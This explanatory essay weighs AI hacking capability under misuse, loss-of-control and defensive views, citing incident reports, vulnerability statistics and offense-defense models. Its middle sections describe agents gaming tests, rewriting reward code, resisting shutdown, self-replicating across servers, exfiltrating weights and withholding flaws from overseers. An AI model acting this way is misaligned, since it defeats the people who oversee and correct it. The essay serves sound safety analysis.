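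The first is the cost of computing. Older automated tools needed little computing power, so a defender could run them everywhere. The most capable AI models need a lot, and more when they work on a problem for longer. A hospital group may be unable to pay for a deep search of all its systems, while an attacker needs to pay for a deep search of only one. The argument about the clinics depends instead on AI being cheap, but both arguments can hold, since a state can spend heavily on one valuable target while criminals run cheap agents against thousands of ordinary ones. The cost argument is weaker for software that many organisations share, because its supplier can search the code once on behalf of all of them.

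The second reason is that AI could automate the whole attack, from scouting the target to doing the damage. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. CNAS explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes it hard to coordinate with a military operation. AI that could carry out such attacks by itself would remove this limit. It would also leave leaders less time to stop an exchange of attacks from escalating.

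The third reason is that AI systems remain unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers. A hospital can't let an agent act freely on its network if the agent sometimes shuts down the wrong machine, but an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage can accept such mistakes.

CNAS expects any advantage for attackers to vary by tool and depend on policy, and doesn't regard it as inevitable. Its September 2025 study described AI's ability to carry out complex operations alone as still at an early stage. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had taken over the British government's simulated company network.

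### Autonomous hacking

A month after the CNAS study, Schneier, Adkins and Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that such automation matters once an AI agent excels in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it isn't a better hacker than a person. They expect AI agents to excel in all four eventually. An unreliable agent that attacks a thousand clinics would matter because of its scale alone.

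In their view, AI makes rare expertise widely available. This helps average criminals most, since the most skilled hackers will probably keep an edge for now. Attackers might also search for new vulnerabilities during an operation, instead of months in advance as they did before. An intruder who finds an unfamiliar program on the clinic's network could have an AI agent examine it immediately, so obscure software would give less protection.

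The essay also describes how defenders might catch up. More people could do vulnerability research, companies could make it a routine operation, and software makers could find and repair flaws before release, as Google now does with Chrome. Eventually an organisation might patch the software it runs without waiting for the supplier, although it is unclear who would be liable if that patch broke something. Schneier and the co-authors call all of this speculation. Schneier later agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but that view assumed that patches reach users quickly, so it is consistent with the essay's warning.

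### Attackers start using it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of AI carrying out most of a real espionage campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, calls the link to China likely. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

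Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

The group mainly used ordinary open-source security tools and wrote its own code to connect them to the model, so the AI contributed labour more than new techniques. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The estimate of 80 to 90% covers only what Anthropic could see the group do with Claude, and any work that people did elsewhere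 would lower the AI's share.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated worked in the same way. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to search security products and network equipment for flaws. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are. The attackers in its cyber cases did all this with Anthropic models weaker than Mythos and Fable.

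In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but errors in their implementation probably interfered with the plan. Google told the software's maker, which released a patch.

Six months later, Google's analysts described what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system worked out exploits from newly published patches and used them with no human involved. The victim data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The system left many traces, so a well-staffed security team would have had a fair chance of noticing it, though a small school probably wouldn't have noticed.

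### Google's figures for 2026

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are increasing overall. The most useful figures come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google also counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

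| Exploited vulnerabilities, average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

Most of the increase came from N-days, flaws that already had a public patch. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published details. The rise in zero-days came largely from August, when attackers exploited 22. The average for the other seven months was between 9 and 10, not much higher than in 2025, so August could be the start of a surge or an outlier.

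These figures count distinct flaws, not victims or losses. A flaw may harm a single organisation, or thousands if the program is widely used. The increase in disclosures isn't bad news in itself, because each one gives defenders something to fix. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, notes that high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only 3% of August's disclosures.

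The flaws that AI finds seem to be more dangerous on average. Of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably discovered, 50% let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference in severity to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems. It also warns that public data undercounts AI discoveries.

A flaw found in good faith can still help attackers. For example, an agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week. Mascellino reports that Google regards the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

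### Criminals and states gain different things

Criminals benefit mainly from the lower cost. When an attack costs $200 instead of $20,000, as in the clinic attack, they can profit from victims who weren't worth attacking before. People who could never have hired an expert can also become attackers. This fits what Anthropic found when it compared 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. High-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

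An intelligence agency could always afford $20,000, and it doesn't need the clinic to pay a ransom, since it may want the health records of one official. Major states already employed people who could find zero-days and write exploits, so AI gives them few new abilities. It mainly eases the limits that CNAS saw in Ukraine, on how many targets they can attack at once and how fast they can prepare. A state with few experts of its own has more to gain, as a criminal group does.

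States may also find it easier to hide their role in attacks. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a government was behind an attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's conclusion that this sign is no longer reliable, because a lone activist and a state service can now run similar campaigns. A government that can't tell who attacked it will struggle to threaten retaliation.

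Cheap, mediocre models are enough to increase crime, so a small advance at the frontier may make little difference to criminals who already profit from the models they have. A state attacking a well-defended target has more use for the best exploit-writing model available.

### Most break-ins need no new flaw

Critics of the misuse view can reply that most intruders don't need to find a vulnerability. They use a stolen password, trick an employee or exploit an old flaw that the victim never patched. If so, AI could become much better at finding new flaws without causing much more crime.

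Several of the cases above support this reply. Most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials, and N-days account for most of the increase in Google's figures. Anthropic thinks that commentators pay too much attention to AI producing exploits at scale, and that AI speeding up every stage of an attack is a greater danger. IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one such attack, drawing on Google's research. The attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours.

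The reply weakens the case against vulnerability discovery considered on its own, but it gives less support to the claim that capable models are safe. An agent that finds flaws can also sort through stolen passwords and find its way around an unfamiliar network, and these abilities seem to have improved together. If a developer removed only the ability to find flaws, criminals would still have most of what they use now.

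Google's figures may also miss many new flaws, because public lists mostly cover products that many organisations use. A missing authorisation check on one company's website may never appear on those lists. The Russian espionage group found flaws of this sort in camera-streaming services and used them to watch victims' live video.

Criminals may also rely on stolen passwords partly because finding a new flaw used to take so much effort. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. If finding new flaws becomes that easy, attackers who have managed without them may start looking for them.

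## The loss-of-control view: what hacking skill adds to a misaligned AI

In the misuse view, every attack starts with a person who wants to attack somebody. People who hold the loss-of-control view think AI hacking skill would be dangerous even without such a person, because an AI system could use it to pursue something nobody asked for.

Suppose the company that makes the clinics' booking software leaves an AI agent running overnight to get the program through its automatic tests. The company wants software that works, but the agent's training rewarded passing tests, so it may change the tests instead of fixing the program. The company foresaw this and locked the test files. An agent with no hacking skill has to repair the program, but a skilled one may find a flaw in the lock and change the tests anyway.

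The general argument has four steps:

1. An AI system may pursue an aim that its developers and users did not intend.
2. More computing power, money, access or time would help with many different aims.
3. Much of what limits an AI system is itself software.
4. So skill at breaking software lets a system with a bad aim do more to achieve it.

### Do AI systems pursue unintended aims?

An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or desires. It is the result that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change.

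There is good evidence that AI agents pursue unintended aims within a single task, though such aims can end when the task does. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in early 2026 that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by any means they can find.

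The evidence for lasting aims is much weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. In one of the studies, researchers trained models on a series of tasks with increasing chances to cheat. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, without being taught to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training didn't eliminate it. In another, researchers placed 16 models in invented crises where they faced shutdown. Models did act to preserve themselves, but harmful action was the only way the test gave them to keep pursuing their goal, so it may have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation.

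The review covers only models released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also point out that nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions, so the evidence for it may remain weak even if the danger is real.

Some sceptics object to the language of AI "going rogue". ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the OpenAI agents that left their test environment in the summer of 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do". This is a fair objection to stories of machines rebelling, but it doesn't refute the first step of the argument, because training can reward behaviour that developers never wanted, as it did with the overnight agent.

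### Would more resources help?

The second step is the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. For example, the overnight agent could pass more tests with a larger computing budget, and it would stop passing tests if somebody switched it off.

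A system won't necessarily seek resources just because they would be useful. If the tests take ten minutes, breaking into another server isn't worth the effort. The incentive grows with the length of the task. Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) that leading laboratories now train models to work independently towards long-term goals. An agent with such a goal does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls. The Palisade researchers think, however, that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves, and the British government's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to do so in its tests.

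*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, adds that an AI agent becomes more capable as it gains computing power, and can use that capability to gain more computing power. A criminal gang can also grow by using stolen money to hire people, but it has to find and train them, while an AI agent could run more copies of itself. This feedback is limited because more computing power lets a model run more copies and work on a problem for longer, but training a better model takes resources on the scale of a leading AI company's.

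### How much of what limits an AI is software?

When a company runs an AI agent, software controls which files the agent can open, which websites it can reach and how much it can spend. Software also keeps the records that people check afterwards, and the off switch is usually a command sent to a server. Any of these programs can have flaws, just as browsers do.

Other limits are harder to hack. The chips are in buildings where people can cut the power, a bank may ask for identity documents, and an employee can refuse a strange request. The owner can also find and fix flaws in the software before an agent exploits them.

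How much skill an agent needs therefore depends on how well people built the limits. ABC News also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who blames the most serious of the summer's incidents on negligence. If he is right, ordinary good security would have made the agents' hacking skill matter less.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most direct test of the whole argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

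METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months. Hacking skill mainly adds to the means, so a more skilled agent with the same motive could make a rogue deployment harder to remove. An agent that never attempts anything harmful doesn't pose this risk, however skilled it is.

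The assessment had limits as an independent check. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central to its findings.

### Getting out and getting resources

People fear that a misaligned AI could leave its intended environment, acquire resources, copy itself elsewhere or interfere with its developer's systems. Each would require more than hacking.

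*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a restricted environment from full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside. The first two have happened, while the last two were still hypothetical in October 2026. An agent that reaches the internet from a test machine hasn't fully escaped, because the model still runs on its developer's chips and the developer can stop it once somebody notices. To escape fully, it would need somewhere else to run and a way to keep running there. It would also need to understand its own situation, and Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence was, on balance, against the models of mid-2025 having this ability.

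Hacking could help an agent steal money or computing power, but the agent would still have to manage what it stole and pay its costs. The UK AISI tested 2025 models and found that they were good at using computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. The models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the identity checks that banks use, so they would probably have needed human helpers to use the ordinary financial system.

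### Copying itself elsewhere

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting the model up on new computers and staying there for a long time. They found that models could do many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested several steps together by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there.

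| Model | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and copied those of the larger Qwen model instead. In a separate run, the smaller Qwen model copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw for each of the three break-ins. It received a single instruction and no further human help.

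Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an outside security expert pointing out that malware has copied itself for decades. But an ordinary worm usually carries a fixed set of exploits and fails on machines patched against them, while these agents worked out how to attack each server. They also had to copy far more data than a worm does, as the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. That model needs two data-centre chips to run.

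The experiment made hacking easier than it usually is. Each server had one simple flaw, no active defences and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack. In the real world, the researchers think the main obstacle would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. The tests measured whether the agents could replicate when told to, but did not measure whether they would try it unprompted.

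An earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite did look at willingness. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%, so the behaviour depended heavily on that specific trigger.

### Interfering with the developer

An agent inside an AI laboratory might tamper with the records of its own behaviour or sabotage research meant to make its successors safer. It would need to understand the laboratory's work and hide what it was doing for a long time. It might not need to hack anything, because the laboratory may already have given it permission to change code and run experiments.

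Hacking skill matters more to a misaligned AI when the laboratory gives it less access. Under Redwood Research's proposal for detailed permissions, an agent could edit only a few files, so it would have to break the permission system to do wider damage. If a laboratory gives its agents broad access, a model could do the same damage without finding any vulnerabilities.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

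In a March 2026 study, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, a future system that would combine several of these abilities. Such an agent could run complete cyber operations without human supervision, at least as well as about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. It could also keep itself running by obtaining computing power, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

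The study treats these agents first as tools that states and criminals would want, and then as attackers in their own right if their operators lost control of them. That could happen because an agent was misaligned, an enemy took it over, or many agents interacted in unforeseen ways. In one example, an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. In a longer scenario set in 2029, an American intelligence agency's prototype escapes during a test. The agency thinks it has dealt with the escape, but months later an unknown attacker with familiar methods appears around the world.

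*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security essay by the study's authors, explains that an agent built to defeat an enemy's defences and keep working under attack would also be the most likely to be able to resist its own operators, so a state can't easily get the military abilities without the ability to resist control.

The study extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its threshold is a month of expert work, which agents would reach in late 2028 on the trend for software tasks and in 2030 on the trend for cyber tasks. The study presents these dates as a rough sketch. It assumes that task length doubles every seven or eight months, but Air and colleagues cite a newer METR estimate of about four months, which would move the date for software tasks to the middle of 2027.

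The study treats loss of control as more speculative than deliberate use. According to the study, early agents would be unlikely to cause it, because a rogue agent would have to fund itself, keep its objectives stable and resist its developer's attempts to regain control of it. Even a population of agents that managed all this might remain a nuisance that the authorities kept in check, as they do cybercriminals. Rogue agents might also bargain with weak governments for protection, but the study calls this highly speculative because it would take diplomatic skills that go far beyond hacking. It describes runaway self-improvement as unlikely but still worth preparing for.

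### Could rogue copies survive and grow?

AI safety researchers disagree about how dangerous such a population would be. Those who worry argue that even AI agents of roughly human ability could be very hard to eliminate. Suitable chips are spread around the world, many sellers do little to check who is buying, and copies could work in separate groups so that finding one group wouldn't expose the rest. Hacker networks and insurgencies have often survived determined attempts to destroy them.

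Others reply that rogue AI copies would be easier to find the more work they did, and that governments could make computing power hard to buy even if they couldn't stop every theft. The copies would also be competing with companies that have far more chips. They would therefore be shut out of most of the world's computing power, and their share would probably shrink as producers handled newer chips more carefully.

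These arguments are compatible, since researchers who think the copies would be hard to eliminate can accept that they would never control even 5% of the world's chips. The disagreement is over how much harm a small, persistent population could do. Hiding also depends on the model's size. Participants in this debate estimated that a future frontier model might need eight to twenty servers with eight top-end chips each, which is difficult to hide. The smaller Qwen model runs on a single chip, but it is a much weaker hacker. As small models improve, rogue copies small enough to hide would become better hackers.

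AI companies have become less strict about replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer counts it among the abilities that trigger one of its levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News reports that some experts find this far-fetched.

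### Power without hacking

Some sceptics question the focus on hacking because they think an AI system could gain power without hacking, and that hacking alone wouldn't give it much power.

An AI with no hacking ability could still be dangerous, because people may hand power to it. A company under pressure from competitors could let AI make more and more of its decisions until nobody understood them well enough to object. An AI could also persuade engineers to adopt the tools it preferred, steer research in its favour, or convince a government to build weapons that the AI later misused.

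Hacking on a huge scale has not given anyone control of a society. Criminals controlled more than 30 million hijacked computers through the Bredolab network, but the authorities shut it down in 2010. Cyberattacks were also not decisive in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that loss of control would require an AI system to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do.

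The sceptics are right that hacking is neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control, but it can still increase the risk. Many of the routes that don't require hacking become easier with it. An AI trying to persuade engineers would do better if it could read their email, and a false order is more convincing when it comes from a general's real account. How much hacking adds depends on how much power people have already given the system. An AI confined to a test machine would gain a lot from it, while one that already runs a company's finances with nobody checking would gain little.

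### Trusting the user but not the model

Much of the policy response to AI hacking skill is deciding who may use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. This addresses the misuse view by keeping the skill away from people who would abuse it.

Vetting users protects much less against a misaligned model than against misuse. A hospital's security team may have good intentions, but it runs the same model that a criminal would have used. Vetting can even increase the risk, because a vetted defender may get a version with fewer safeguards, give it the source code and passwords it needs to search for flaws, and leave it working overnight. Safeguards that look for harmful requests won't help if the request was harmless and the agent chose a harmful way to fulfil it. METR's assessment concerned agents inside AI companies, whose employees are among the most trusted users.

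Someone who trusts the user but not the model needs limits on the model itself, such as isolation, narrow permissions and close monitoring, as well as good evidence of how it behaves when it could cheat without being caught. Fixing vulnerabilities also helps, because a patch that keeps out a criminal also keeps out an AI agent, provided the model that wrote the patch can be trusted.

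## Does finding more flaws leave fewer for attackers?

All three views depend on how many flaws remain after defenders have searched. Mozilla thinks flaws are finite and expects defenders to find them all. People who hold the misuse view expect attackers to keep finding flaws that defenders missed. People worried about loss of control ask how many flaws a capable agent could still find in the software that limits it. A simple calculation suggests that the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, at different times.

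### A small model

Suppose some software contains N flaws. An attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one first with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

N × a × (1 − d)

The numbers below are illustrative, with N set at 1,000.

| Tools on both sides | a | d | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
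| Weak | 0.02 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Better | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Very good | 0.2 | 0.95 | 10 |

Equal access to better tools can raise risk before lowering it. With the better tools, defenders fix six times as many flaws as before, but the attacker has more than twice as many to use, because the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises fivefold while the share that defenders leave open falls only from 90% to 40%. With the very good tools, the attacker's chance doubles, but the share left open falls to 5%, so the attacker has fewer flaws to use than at the start.

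How much these totals matter depends on the attacker. Suppose the 1,000 flaws are in 100 programs, ten in each, and a clinic runs one of them. An attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw in that program is about 17% with weak tools, 34% with better ones and 10% with very good ones. An intelligence agency that wants one official's health records from that clinic has roughly these odds. In all three cases, a ransomware gang willing to attack users of any of the 100 programs is almost certain to have a usable flaw.

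### Why the risk rises and then falls

Garfinkel and Dafoe derived the general result in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), before language models could find serious flaws. They measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it can expect to find, A for the attacker and D for the defenders. As long as neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect to gain A × (N − D) / N zero-days. This is the formula above, with a = A/N and d = D/N. The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left.

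If both sides' efforts grow in proportion, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises to a peak and then falls. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the peak is 250. If the defenders find five times as many flaws as the attacker, the peak is only 50. In both cases, the peak comes when the defenders find half of all the flaws. Defenders could therefore improve for years, from finding almost none of the flaws to finding nearly half, while the number the attacker can use keeps rising.

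Garfinkel and Dafoe compare finding flaws to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because the attacker goes around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. In software, if attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they will seldom find the same ones, which leaves attackers plenty to exploit. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers have few left to use.

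Defending a ship against missiles works differently. Each interceptor can miss, and the ship probably can't fire enough of them to be sure of stopping every missile. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors then doubles the expected number of hits on the ship. The defensive view depends on software being more like the border, in that defenders can eventually run out of flaws to find.

For automated discovery, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect was ambiguous, because the attacker's early advantage might be offset if both sides' tools found the same flaws. They expected a decisive win for defenders who could find a large majority of their own flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. The National Academies also expect attackers to gain first, though for different reasons. The model covers a single round of searching, so it can't be used to estimate how many years the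 dangerous period would last.

### Does the supply run out?

Risk falls at the end of the curve only if defenders can use up the supply of flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found little evidence that they could. Rescorla used a public database to test whether people found fewer flaws in a release as it got older. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, showed no clear decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. On the most favourable reading of the data, the supply halved about every two and a half years, but it may not have been shrinking at all.

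The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) took the result as a sign that the supply of flaws was practically inexhaustible. It used a rule of thumb that commercial code has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines. A product with 30 million lines would then have 10,000 such bugs, and fixing 50 a year would hardly reduce the number.

Rescorla drew a radical conclusion from this. Publishing a flaw exposes everyone who hasn't installed the patch, while an honest finder who keeps quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

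p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_public is the damage attackers do after publication, and C_private is the damage they do while the flaw is still secret. If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 91%. If the supply of flaws were nearly endless and finders came across them at random, p would be close to zero. Rescorla did not extend the conclusion to automatic discovery, which the paper says may well be worthwhile.

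Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the claim in 2006 with better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared more than most about security, and used its change records to trace when each of 140 flaws had entered the code. The first version they studied, from May 1998, already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the flaws in that first version. Finding the first half of those reported had taken at least 2.6 years.

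So the supply of old flaws did shrink, though slowly. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline in discoveries may have come from fewer people looking. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became more secure as they aged.

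AI makes that estimate of 67.6% harder to interpret. The model projected it from the flaws people were finding with the methods of the time, and Mythos Preview has since found a 27-year-old flaw in the same system. A better tool speeds up the search in the kinds of places where people already look, but it also finds flaws that nobody could find before. N in the formula is the number of flaws that somebody could find with current tools, so it can grow as tools improve, even if nobody writes new code.

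Researchers at Arizona State University kept finding more flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as they improved their methods, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). They first found around 300 with older GPT models. A better workflow raised the total to around 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. If they had stopped at 300, they could not have known how many they had missed.

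The best sign that defenders can run out of flaws to find comes from curl, where Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. It seems defenders can find nearly all the flaws that the tools of the day can detect in a small, heavily audited program. The Linux kernel is clearly far from that point, and the clinics' booking software, which perhaps nobody has ever searched for flaws, is probably even further.

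### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The model also assumes that the two searches are independent. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, the flaws an attacker finds will tend to be ones defenders have already found. With the better tools in the table, defenders fix 60% of all flaws. If they fix 90% of the flaws that the attacker's AI would find, the attacker is left with 10 usable flaws instead of 40.

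Before AI, this overlap was fairly small. Rescorla admitted in a 2004 mailing-list exchange that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question". A year later, Ozment used data on rediscovery to argue against Rescorla's paper. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, draws on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits gathered over 14 years. Other people found and disclosed less than 1% of the underlying flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such flaws are either very hard to find or so common that two searchers seldom find the same one.

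Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. The study also counted only flaws that became public, but critics of government stockpiles worry more about a rival finding the same flaw and keeping it secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap among flaws reported to software makers. Of more than 2,600 flaws, 12.7% had been found independently by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. (An earlier version, announced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), gave 15% to 20%, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.) For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

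Developers who receive AI-assisted reports now say that different people more often report the same flaw. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, sees independent groups that use language models report the same flaw while it is still under embargo, the period when the finder and the software's maker keep it secret while a fix is prepared. Bagnall (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

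| Source | Flaws counted | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, 2002–2016 | 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Reports to software makers, up to 2017 | 12.7% |
| Bagnall | Valid reports to Samba, 2026 | perhaps a third |

These figures cover different kinds of software and were counted in different ways, and the last is one developer's rough impression, so they don't establish a trend. But a rise is likely when thousands of people can run the same model on the same code. It would undermine Rescorla's case for keeping quiet about flaws, since an attacker would probably find them anyway. It would also shorten the life of exploits that governments and criminals keep in reserve. Easier searching should expose many of these exploits if they lasted 6.9 years because the flaws were hard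 to find. If they lasted because flaws are so common, their owners will lose individual exploits and find replacements.

Other evidence also suggests that different ways of searching can find largely different flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 AI agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and could use a shared forum to decide together where to search. They found many flaws that agents working independently on assigned code missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. An attacker who organises agents in an unusual way might therefore find flaws that a defender's standard search misses.

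Duplicate reports also come from people who report what they find, and attackers have a reason to search differently. A patient attacker could run the popular tool first, discard the flaws it finds and look for others. Two researchers may therefore find the same flaws more often than a researcher and an attacker would.

CyberScoop reported in May that older models could spot many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. Defenders with a cheap model might therefore find and fix many of the flaws that an attacker with the best model would use.

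The flaws defenders find should overlap most with those an attacker could use when an AI laboratory checks its own security with the model it wants to contain. The model's search should find most of the flaws it could later exploit. But this works only if the model reports everything it finds. A misaligned model could report 95 of 100 flaws and withhold five that it knew how to exploit, and the laboratory would think it was nearly safe.

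### New code brings new flaws

Software also changes while people search it. As another illustration, suppose defenders remove 60% of 1,000 flaws in a year, leaving 400, and new code adds 600. The next year starts with 1,000 flaws again, and this can continue indefinitely. If defenders instead remove 95% each year, the total at the start of each year settles at about 630, nearly all of them new. If developers also catch 95% of new flaws before release, only 30 get in each year, and the total settles at about 32. Once defenders are good at removing old flaws, most of the remaining improvement has to come from checking new code, as Google's agents do every day for Chrome.

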